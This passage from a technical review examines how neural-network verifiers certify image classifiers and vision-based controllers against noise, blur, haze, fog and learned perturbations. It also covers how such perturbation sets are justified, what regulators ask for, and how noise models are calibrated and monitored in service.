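| Network | Pixel noise only | Kernel changes up to 0.1, pixel radius 0.01 | Kernel changes up to 0.1, pixel radius 0.04 | Combined set, main comparison |
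|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval21 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| MNIST-FC | 5% | 21% | 33% | 75% |
| Sri-ResNet-A | 20% | 49% | 61% | 65% |
| CIFAR100 | 0% | 85% | 88% | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | 20% | 70% | 75% | 99% |

Duong and colleagues conclude that networks that withstand specific disturbances do not generalise to broader ones. Their comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The combined set includes every image in the pixel-noise set of the same radius, because all the kernel changes can be zero, so it was certain in advance to have at least as many counterexamples. The radii may also differ. The pixel-only percentages are identical to those the separate experiment lists for a radius of 0.01, so the main comparison may compare noise of 2.5 levels with blur plus noise of 10 levels.

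A counterexample in the combined set also doesn't mean that the network fails on blur alone. If the margin is 1, and blur and pixel noise can each lower it by 0.6 and together by 1.2, the network withstands either one but not both.

A more serious problem is that the kernel weights need not sum to 1, although they do in any real blur. Duong and colleagues give the example of a 5-by-5 kernel for motion blur at any angle from 0 to 45 degrees, with 11 weights that each range from 0 to 1/5. Blur along one line uses five of these weights at 1/5 each, but all 11 can sum to anything from 0, which turns the picture black, to 2.2, which more than doubles its brightness. Adding the identity kernel, as the general definition requires, shifts the range to between 1 and 3.2. The set therefore includes brightening that no blur produces. The LPIPS limit removes the most extreme images, but a moderately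 brighter picture could pass it. A network that fails on such a picture may have a problem with exposure rather than blur.

VeriDou could exclude these images without a new method. Setting the change in the central weight to minus the sum of the other changes would keep the weights summing to 1 and the layer linear. Repeating the experiment with this constraint would show how many of the counterexamples depend on brightening.

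Some published results already separate the effects. Duong and colleagues also tested fixed-shape blur, whose weights do sum to 1. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on 300 problems with horizontal motion blur.

| Perturbation set | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur of fixed shape | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Each kernel weight free | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free weights, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
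| Free weights, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The 73 refuted problems in the first row are the best evidence here that realistic blur alone is enough to make these networks fail, because the other rows also include brightening, pixel noise or both. We can't test the two predictions with these totals, since that would require knowing whether the same images withstood both pixel noise and blur.

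The Oval21 networks, the only ones that Duong and colleagues describe as robustly trained, had by far the fewest counterexamples in the combined set. This could be because their training also made them robust to blur. But the five groups of networks also differ in size, architecture and the images they classify, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

### Runway objects and hazy road signs

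Two earlier studies used verification to test the same networks' robustness to both pixel boxes and realistic disturbances. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) examined an Airbus prototype that classifies 32-by-32 greyscale images as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. Using the Marabou verifier, they modelled noise as a pixel box, brightness as a uniform shift, and contrast as a scaling of every pixel's distance from a fixed mean, and they also combined noise with brightness. The table covers the 1,097 correctly classified images whose analysis finished within the overall time limit.

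| Noise radius | Largest brightness shift | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1,073 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 958 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 235 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 194 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 14 |

Results for contrast were similar to those for brightness. When contrast could rise or fall by half, Elboher and colleagues proved the classifier robust on 839 of the 1,145 images it classified correctly. They conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, and find this reassuring because outdoor lighting is hard to predict.

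For changes of equal size, brightness could not have done worse than noise, because the box contains every brightness shift up to its radius. So only the size of the gap is informative, 1,073 images for brightness against 14 for noise. An engineer who saw only the box result would think this classifier is far more fragile under changing light than it is. However, the brightness proofs leave out the clipped images that a camera would record when a shift pushes pixels past their maximum value. The formula does not clip, so a shift of 0.5 turns a pixel of 0.8 into 1.3, a value no camera produces.

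Adding the largest brightness shift to the noise reduced the number of robustness proofs from 235 to 52. Some of that drop may come from cases the verifier could not decide. Even for noise alone at radius 0.05, it refuted robustness for 325 images and left 537 undecided.

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared networks, which bears more directly on the two predictions than the runway study's comparison of disturbances on one network. They modelled haze by mixing each pixel with a fixed haze colour, so level 0 leaves the image unchanged and level 1 covers it completely. For two small classifiers of speed-limit signs, they used Marabou to find the smallest pixel radius and lowest haze level that caused an error. They published these limits for six of the 30 images they verified.

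| Image | Pixel limit, network 1A | Pixel limit, network 1B | Haze limit, 1A | Haze limit, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On images 4 and 52, network 1B tolerates larger pixel changes but less haze. On the other four images, the pixel limits are equal but the haze limits differ, by a factor of two for image 114. Paterson and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel changes is not enough to judge how a network handles haze.

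Within each network, however, images in the same table with a higher pixel limit tend to tolerate more haze. For network 1A, the average haze limit rises from 0.54 to 0.71 to 0.76 as the pixel limit rises from 0.002 to 0.006 to 0.010. For 1B, it rises from 0.23 to 0.64 to 0.73. An image that the network classifies by a wide margin probably tolerates more disturbance of any kind. Six selected images are too few to establish this, but the pixel limit may be more useful for identifying at-risk images than for choosing a network.

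Paterson and colleagues tested robustness to contrast and blur but did not prove it. In their tests, one network handled haze fairly well and contrast poorly, so robustness does not always carry over between realistic disturbances either. Their formal verification for haze also revealed an error that testing had missed. On one CIFAR-10 image, testing put the haze limit at 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.072. The network classified the image correctly again at 0.18.

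### Training on small pixel changes

Much more evidence comes from testing networks on corrupted images. The standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Researchers then compare the test accuracy of ordinary networks with that of networks trained on adversarial examples from a small ball. These accuracies do not guarantee how a network will classify any image outside the benchmark.

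The effect of L-infinity adversarial training on robustness to common corruptions depends strongly on the training radius. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained the same architecture at several radii and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave 74.5%, training at 1/255 gave 82.7%, and training at 8/255 gave 73.8%. The corruptions change images by far more than 1/255, so the gain at that radius is evidence that robustness to small pixel changes carries over. The network trained at 8/255 was more robust to L-infinity perturbations, but it lost so much accuracy on clean images that the benefit on corrupted images disappeared.

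The gain almost vanished on larger photographs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, L-infinity training raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7%, even after a search for the best radius. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that such training lowered accuracy on the full ImageNet-C. One adversarially trained network reached 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training, and a larger one reached 35.0% instead of 45.0%. About 8 of the 10 points that the first network lost would be expected from its lower accuracy on clean images.

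Rusak and colleagues got better results by training on random Gaussian noise. This raised accuracy on the benchmark's non-noise corruptions from 42.3% to 47.1%, with almost no loss on clean images. Training on random noise can therefore improve robustness outside the L-infinity box, sometimes more than worst-case training does.

The strongest support for carry-over comes from tests on other attacks rather than on random corruptions. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests networks on twelve attacks after training each network against only one. The L-infinity network averages 61.7% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for one trained in an L2 ball and 45.3% for one trained against StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image. Those averages include the attacks used in training. On the nine attacks that none of the three networks trained against,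 the averages are 61.8%, 50.6% and 43.8%. The L-infinity ball was the best starting point of the three, but only 13.2% of images survived all twelve attacks, so each attack still needs to be checked separately.

### Fog, contrast and frequency

In many of these studies, adversarial training on small pixel changes helps against noise and blur but often hurts on fog and contrast, a pattern that average scores hide. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain it by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad changes, such as a sky that gradually darkens from one side to the other, and high frequencies describe detail that changes from pixel to pixel. Fog and contrast mainly alter low frequencies, while independent noise and many kinds of blur affect more of the fine detail. Yin and colleagues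 propose that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad shapes and shading, which would make it less sensitive to noise but more sensitive to fog.

One test of the explanation placed a filter that removes fine detail in front of an ordinary network. If the explanation is right, the filter should have similar effects to adversarial training. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10-C in percent.

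| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Filter that removes fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 |

The filter has the same pattern of gains and losses. In another test, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed total size but restricted it to certain frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one at the lowest frequencies, but the adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies.

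The adversarially trained network is about as accurate on brightened images as on clean ones, so its lower brightness score in the table reflects lower accuracy in general, not lower robustness. Fog, however, reduces its accuracy by almost 15 points, compared with only 6 for the ordinary network.

The frequency of a disturbance only partly explains whether a network is robust to it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. This training lowered accuracy on the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, although it should have helped if only frequency mattered. They suggest that high frequencies are easier for networks to ignore than low ones, because natural images contain most of their information at low frequencies.

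Newer work supports the general idea but not a fixed trade-off. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks for texture-based tasks rely heavily on low frequencies, so fog reduces their accuracy sharply and blur barely does. Removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy under corruption by up to 40%. Noise training also does not always make a network worse in fog. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), adding Gaussian noise to patches of the training images raised accuracy on fog from 38.4% to 40.2% and on contrast from 45.8% to 47.8%. Yin and colleagues found that training with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image changes, gave 94.6% accuracy on fog and improved accuracy on nearly every other corruption too.

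If the frequency explanation is right, the gains on shot noise may be smaller in processed photographs. The benchmark adds noise to each pixel independently, but demosaicing spreads real noise over several pixels and so moves part of it to lower frequencies, where learning to ignore only the finest detail may help less.

### Networks certified in the box

Verifiers usually cannot certify adversarially trained networks, so the results above concern robustness to attacks rather than certified robustness. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tested networks whose L-infinity robustness they had also certified. They used six training methods on MNIST digits at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, then measured accuracy on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits. Certified training did better than ordinary training on every corruption except brightness. Across MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, they report gains on blur,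 noise and pixelation but difficulties with brightness and contrast. They attribute the difficulties to changes across the whole image, which fall outside the neighbourhood that training protects.

Other results on the same digits suggest the opposite. *MNIST-C* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, reports that three adversarially trained networks were less accurate on it than an ordinary one, and Rusak and colleagues found the same tendency. The networks and training methods differ between studies, and nobody seems to have worked out which difference explains the conflicting results. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) reports that certificates from randomised smoothing also suffer drastic losses on the low-frequency corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

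Mao and colleagues also found that a network's rank in certified accuracy had little relation to its rank on corrupted images. On MNIST, this is weak evidence against the first prediction because the six methods' certified accuracies barely differ. They all lie between 93.6% and 94.0% at radius 0.3, and between 98.2% and 98.5% at 0.1. A more informative result is that changing the training radius from 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference for most corruptions.

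Their measure can also make certified training look better than it is in practice, because they divide accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their most accurate certified network classifies 54% of clean images correctly, compared with 91% for ordinary training. If the certified network lost no accuracy under corruption and the ordinary one lost a fifth of its accuracy, the ordinary network would still be more accurate, at 73% to 54%.

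### An experiment that could decide the matter

Choosing between the two predictions would require certifying a group of networks within the L-infinity box and then testing the same networks on recorded sensor data. Mao and colleagues come closest to this, but they use synthetic corruptions. Kireev and colleagues cite one study in which gains on synthetic changes did not necessarily carry over to real ones, and another in which training on synthetic blur helped with real blur.

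The networks should share an architecture and training data but vary widely in certified accuracy. Some could be trained in the ordinary way, some with certified training at several radii, and some with random noise. A camera would record each test scene once in good light and sharp focus, and many times with dim light, poor focus, wrong exposure and movement. The verifier would certify a box around each good image, and the researchers would count each network's errors on the other recordings of that scene. They would include only scenes that every network classifies correctly in the good image, so that differences in ordinary accuracy don't decide the result.

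The box prediction would gain strong support if networks with higher certified accuracy made fewer errors on dim, blurred and badly exposed recordings. If they improved only in dim light, certified accuracy would mainly indicate robustness to noise. The researchers should also check whether the gap between a network's two highest scores on the good image predicts the errors as well as the certified radius does. If it does, a verifier is unnecessary for this purpose, because computing the gap takes only a single run of the network.

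## Who vouches for the noise model?

A proof covers only the inputs in the perturbation set, so someone has to show that the sensor's readings fall inside it. Under the contract that Cheng and colleagues proposed, the sensor's designers would have to promise that no reading falls outside the set, or state how likely a reading is to fall outside it.

More realistic perturbation sets usually need more evidence to justify them. A box assumes only that no element is ever wrong by more than the radius. A blur formula assumes a kernel shape, a range of strengths and a way that the camera encodes brightness. If a trained network generates the set, the set's accuracy depends on what the network learned from its training images, which nobody can determine by inspecting its weights. Realistic sets also exclude more inputs, so a disturbance that their designers overlooked is more likely to fall outside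 them.

### Generators as perturbation sets

For disturbances without a usable formula, such as fog, researchers can train a generator network G that turns an input x₀ and a few latent variables z into an image. G then serves as the perturbation layer, and the verifier checks the tested network f on G(x₀, z) for every z in some range. The weights of G come from training data, whereas those of a blur layer come from physics.

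*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. A camera on the wing takes a picture, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple formula then converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The generator takes the true position and heading plus two latent variables and outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

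It began as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to make images that a second network, itself trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. Because that generator was too complex for the verifier, they trained a simpler network to copy it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list this copy among the simplifications that made the proof possible, along with reducing the original 200-by-360-pixel colour images to the small grey ones.

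Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each cell for all latent values. They followed these bounds from one time step to the next and proved that an aircraft on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of straight ahead ends up near the centre within 16 seconds.

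The proof covers every image the generator can produce and no others, as Katz and colleagues state explicitly. To see how well the generator covers its training images, they computed the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator can make. This check can't show how well the generator covers images it was not trained on, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 after early verification results revealed distorted images near the ends of the range. That was sensible, but it means verification results helped determine which images the proof covers.

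A real frame would almost never lie exactly in such a set, because four numbers cannot reproduce the random noise in 128 pixels. One remedy is to add a small error to every generated image, as in the earlier proof that combined blur with pixel noise. The proof then also covers real frames close enough to a generated image for the same position and heading. Katz and colleagues mention adding pixel noise as future work.

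### Learned fog and learned driving scenes

The generators that Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use for classifiers start from a photograph x₀ and change it. The set is therefore centred on one image, as in ordinary local robustness. Two further networks, μ and σ, give the typical latent value and its spread for that photograph, and the set contains

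G(x₀, μ(x₀) + zσ(x₀)) for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

Such generators usually end in an S-shaped curve that keeps pixel values in range. Verifiers enclose the curve between straight lines, which can produce false counterexamples. Wu and colleagues tighten the enclosure only around each false counterexample and try again. The table shows some of their results. Each row covers 100 correctly classified images, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

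| Images | Learned change | Proved, δ = 0.1 | Proved, δ = 0.2 | Proved, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| MNIST | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |

So for 64 photographs, no foggy version that the generator can make with δ = 0.2 changes the label. We can't translate this into a statement about real fog, such as a visibility in metres, because δ is measured in standard deviations of a latent variable. For the same reason, the rows are not comparable with one another.

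Wu and colleagues cite a theorem under which a well-trained generator comes close to nearly every real change, but they warn that its conditions may not hold in practice. They recommend inspecting the generated images and the counterexamples. A counterexample is an image, so a person can see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect, and a generator that never produces dense fog makes proofs easier to obtain.

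Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a method called SEVIN to verify two steering controllers in a driving simulator. SEVIN uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image into eight numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. For left-turn images, for example, they draw a convex shape around the compressed versions and try to prove that the controller steers left on every image the decoder builds from a point in that shape. Both controllers passed all five checks on clean images, and each proof took less than a second. When brightness could vary by half in either direction, the larger controller failed two of the five.

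These proofs apply to rebuilt images. To extend them to the simulator's own frames, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller's output changes very little, ideally by about 1%, when a rebuilt image replaces the original. Even if that is true, the safety checks leave no margin for the change. They require a steering value of at most 0 for a left turn, so a rebuilt image could give −0.001 and pass while the original gives 0.001 and steers right. Requiring the value to be below 0 by more than the largest possible change would prevent this.

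A frame's compressed version must also lie inside the shape, which contains only points within two standard deviations of the mean, plus a small margin. In eight dimensions, only about 14% of normally distributed points lie within two standard deviations of the mean if the spread is equal in every direction. If the compressed frames are distributed roughly this way, the shape leaves out most of the frames it is meant to represent.

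Newer generators have latent variables that are easier to interpret. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use physical quantities such as lighting, each with its own interval, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. They tested their verifier on a simulated car that has to brake before an obstacle. With an older GAN as the generator, it proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed safe and found failures in the other 3,464. Cai and colleagues had left 38% of the cells undecided.

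Their own generator was closer to held-out colour frames than the GAN was, with a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.118 against 0.191. An error of 0.118 is still about 15 grey levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, or 30 if they run from 0 to 1. A set can therefore have realistic structure and still miss the actual frames by more than the radius of a typical pixel box. The proof also allows the lighting to change at every control step, 20 times a second. This makes a successful proof stronger, but a counterexample might depend on flicker that never occurs.

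Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces, and all their frames come from a simulator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) acknowledges that real-world use would require further guarantees about the step from simulation to reality. For simple scenes, the image generator need not be learned. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026), the generator's weights follow from the geometry of the camera and a known flat target, so justifying them requires a camera calibration rather than a representative set of photographs.

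### A wildfire detector and its blur formula

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real sensor. It describes a collaboration between the Hebrew University and Elbit Systems on Elbit's aircraft-mounted wildfire detector. One network picks out suspicious spots in infrared video. A second receives two 25-by-25-pixel crops for each spot, one from an earlier frame and one from the current frame, and the system raises an alarm if this network's score exceeds a threshold. The team verified the second network by planting artificial fires in 2,011 backgrounds recorded in flight.

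The first property checked was that making a fire up to twice as intense never lowers the detector's score for it below the starting value. The change in intensity has only one parameter, so a single linear layer in front of the detector is enough to represent it.

The other property concerns blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its energy over a patch of about 5 by 5 pixels. The spread differs slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplied a formula that takes the fire's position within the central pixel (two numbers) and a blur parameter, and gives the energy in each of the 25 pixels. Multiplying by the fire's intensity gives the final patch. The team wanted to prove that the detector's score stays at or above the threshold for every position, blur and intensity in the allowed ranges.

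The formula contains operations that verifiers do not support, so the team trained a network with 18,521 parameters to imitate the formula and placed this network in front of the detector. They ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of four hours per blur problem.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Average time for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger fire never scores below its starting value | 1,134 | 877 | 0 | 4 minutes |
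| Detection under every allowed blur, position and intensity | 548 | 212 | 1,251 | 2 h 14 min |

The paper describes 1,698 blur problems in one place, but its results add up to 2,011. In the first row, any drop in score counts as a counterexample, even if the score stays well above the threshold, so the 877 counterexamples there are not necessarily missed fires. A counterexample in the second row means the detector misses a fire, provided the imitating network produced the right patch. The team can check this by putting the same four numbers into the manufacturer's formula and running the detector once.

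No single run can do this for the 548 proofs. Each proof supports one step of an argument, and the other steps rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's formula describes the optics | Optical modelling and laboratory measurements | Sensors that differ from those measured |
| The ranges include every sensor and fire of interest | Manufacturing limits and earlier tests, with confidential values | Sensors that age or leave the limits |
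| The imitating network matches the formula | Errors on training and validation data below the sensor's noise floor | Parameter values between the tested ones |
| The detector passes for every parameter value | Proof by α,β-CROWN | Rounding and program errors |

Each proof also holds fixed the real noise in its background, which comes from a recording. The same scene a moment later would have different noise and would need a new proof.

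### From sampled errors to every parameter value

The third claim in the chain, argued by Refaeli and colleagues, is that the imitating network's error is negligible because it is smaller than the sensor's noise. This claim needs the closest look because they measured the error on a sample of parameter values, but the proof is about all of them.

If the error stays below the noise floor at all 10,000 random parameter values in the validation set, the formula for failure-free trials gives 99% confidence that the error exceeds the floor in at most 0.05% of the parameter range. But a region that spans 14% of each of the four ranges takes up only 0.14⁴, or 0.04%, of the full parameter range, and a validation set of this size would miss it completely about once in 50 times. The verifier would still check the detector in that region, but possibly on the wrong patches.

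A share of 0.04% may be acceptable if position, blur and intensity are all random, but each sensor's blur stays nearly constant. If a sensor's blur falls in the bad region, about 0.3% (0.14³) of its fires will fall there too, seven times the overall rate. The calculation also assumes that the largest error at each point is below the noise floor. Refaeli and colleagues do not specify whether their figures are averages or maxima, and an average could hide large errors at a few points.

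An error below the noise floor can also matter more than noise of the same size, because errors shared across pixels do not cancel. If the detector weighted all 25 pixels equally, independent noise would affect the score 5 times as much as noise in one pixel, but an imitation error in the same direction in every pixel would affect it 25 times as much as an error in one. The imitation error would also recur in every frame.

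A Lipschitz constant, as in camera-motion verification, would strengthen the argument by bounding the imitation error between the points of a fine grid. With 100 values for each of the four parameters, the grid has 100 million points. Checking them all is practical for such a small network if the manufacturer's formula also runs quickly. The verifier would then let each of the 25 pixels deviate by the resulting bound, so a proof would cover the formula itself. This would add 25 inputs to a problem that already times out on 62% of backgrounds. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the imitating network in future work.

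### The box needs evidence too

Checking whether a recorded error lies inside a box takes one comparison per element, while checking it against a generator requires searching for the closest image the generator can produce. Developers who use a box could therefore easily supply evidence for it, but many of the competition's radii come without any, and later studies copy those radii.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, presented at a 2025 workshop, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues took their radii from the verification competition. They used 0.03 (about 8 grey levels) and 0.05 (about 13) for MNIST digits, and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. They asked how often α,β-CROWN reports a counterexample that an expert would not consider a mistake. In one case, a network's output changed from 0 to 6 on a digit that looked like both.

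They could not inspect every image, so they used other classifiers in place of the expert, 9 for the digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. A counterexample counted as a false positive if about 30% of these classifiers agreed with the tested network's answer. They then checked the results for one network of each kind by hand. For the digits at radius 0.03, the corrected counts are 79 false positives among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%. For CIFAR-10, the corrected counts are 35 among 615, or 5.7%.

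A change of 8 grey levels can hardly turn a clear 0 into a 6, so most of these digits were probably already ambiguous. Afzal and colleagues also tried a weaker property, which allows the network to give any label that the stand-in classifiers consider plausible for the original image. On the same network, false positives fell to 22 out of 682, but the number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307.

About nine in ten of the digit counterexamples were genuine mistakes to the human eye, which supports using the box as a minimum requirement. But a person who can tell that an image still shows a 7 usually can't tell whether a camera's noise could have produced it. Experts can check the label by eye, but they need sensor measurements to check the radius.

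### What users may read into a certificate

Even with a well-chosen set, people may expect more from a certificate than it provides. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the word "certified" suggests a general improvement in security, although a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. The current answer may be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image, and an image that an attacker has already altered can have one too.

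They fear that developers who trust certificates will drop other safeguards, and warn of "security theater". They answer the objection that even partial protection improves security by arguing that the benefit can be lost if users overestimate the protection. The concern is reasonable, but they did not study how users interpret certificates, and they call for such research themselves.

Cullen and colleagues write about attacks, but their main point also applies to noise. A laboratory test certifies a ball around a clean image with a known label, but a system in service has only the noisy reading. If a verifier certifies a ball around that reading, and the noise is no larger than the radius, then the clean image lies in the same ball and would get the same answer, so the noise has not changed the answer. Whether the answer is right depends on the network's accuracy on clean images, which requires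 a different kind of test to establish.

They also note that a radius by itself means little to a user who does not know how far apart typical inputs are. For sensor noise, the most useful context is the source of the radius, the share of recorded errors that fell within it, and the recording conditions. A user could then see that a certificate based on noise recorded in daylight does not cover dusk.

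### What regulators ask for

Aviation authorities start from the operating conditions. In slides about its work with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Collins Aerospace (2023) asks how a system responds to inputs near the edge of its operational design domain, the range of conditions it is designed for. The company compares these inputs to the abnormal ones that engineers already use in robustness tests under DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software.

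EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the joint project, which examined how formal methods could help show that a machine-learning component has been developed properly. The project used a network that estimates a part's remaining useful life, the same task as the Collins benchmark in the verification competition. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* dates the report to April 2023 and describes formal methods as an efficient way to meet some certification objectives.

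A proof can help with those objectives once someone has stated the perturbation set. A separate EASA research project on approving machine-learning applications also covered the evidence behind such a set. According to EASA, the project examined whether data are representative, whether performance generalises to new data, and whether the model and its training are robust. Representativeness applies directly to a noise model, because the recordings behind it have to represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. EASA intends the findings to support its rulemaking on AI. In the United States, NASA (2024) identified the evidence needed to assure machine-learnt components in aircraft.

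Kirov's 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, describes the planned aviation industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 as still in development. Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks.

For a camera, an engineer would have to translate the operating conditions into numbers. The darkest permitted scene determines the highest gain and so the largest random noise. The temperature range affects the noise that heat adds, the vehicle's speed and the exposure time bound the motion blur, and the mount's tolerance limits the viewing angle. These disturbances are all foreseeable and have measurable ranges. Rain on the lens is also foreseeable but has no such simple range, so the engineer would need recordings of it, a learned generator, or a rule against operating the system with a wet lens.

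### Calibrating a noise model on recordings

Measured ranges and formulas still have to match what the sensor records. A sound procedure uses two separate groups of recordings. Engineers use the first to fit the model's shape, such as the slope and intercept of the line that relates noise variance to brightness, and the second to decide how large the perturbation set must be.

This second step extends the earlier method for measuring a box's radius to other sets. Each recording gets a score, which is the largest error in any element for a box, nᵀΣ⁻¹n for an ellipsoid, or the distance to the closest image that a generator can produce. If the engineers make the set just large enough to include the highest score among 459 independent recordings, conformal inference gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of new recordings under the same conditions will fall outside it. This holds even if the noise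 model is poor, because the higher scores make the set larger. The verifier may then be unable to prove the property over the whole set.

The engineers should count cameras or recording sessions rather than frames, because frames from one camera are not independent. If they test 20 cameras and choose a set that contains the errors of all 20, up to 14% of all cameras could still produce errors outside it, at 95% confidence. They would need about 300 cameras to bring that figure below 1%. Manufacturers who measure every unit before delivery already have data on this scale.

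Pooling recordings from different conditions can also hide the fact that a set misses one condition entirely. If night recordings make up less than 1% of the total, a set can contain 99% of all recordings and none of those made at night. Engineers therefore need a separate limit for each important condition, or at least a check that no condition accounts for most of the exceptions. They also need a good reference image for each recording, which is easy to get on a test bench but hard to get on a road. Wu and colleagues note that photographing the same street at different times can be costly.

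### Monitoring in service

After calibration, pixels fail, lenses get dirty and software updates alter the image processing, so a noise model that was correct at delivery may be wrong a year later. A system in service has no clean reference image, but it can measure much of the noise. Many sensors have a strip of covered pixels at the edge that records read noise and offsets in every frame. Where nothing in the scene moves, the system can use the two-frame method from the EMVA standard to measure the noise that changes between frames, then compare it with the value the model predicts at that brightness.

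Neither measurement reveals blur or a fixed pattern. The sharpness of edges in familiar objects, such as lane markings, can indicate whether focus has drifted. To check for a fixed pattern, maintenance staff can record frames with the lens covered and frames of an evenly lit surface, then compare both sets with the original calibration frames.

The monitor needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. If the limit contains the noise in 99% of frames, the noise from a camera running at 30 frames per second will exceed it about every three seconds even when nothing is wrong. It is better to count the frames that exceed the limit over a longer period. In ten seconds of normal operation, about 3 of the 300 frames should. If these frames occur independently, 15 or more would appear by chance in less than one in a million such periods, so a count that high would strongly suggest that the noise has changed.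 In practice they tend to cluster, so engineers would have to set the threshold from recordings of normal operation.

An alarm means the evidence for the perturbation set no longer applies, even if the network is still giving correct answers. The system can then slow down, rely on another sensor or hand control to a person. Engineers can record the new noise, enlarge the set and run the verifier again. If the proofs still succeed, the network can stay in service unchanged. Otherwise, the engineers have to repair the sensor, retrain the network or restrict the conditions in which it operates.
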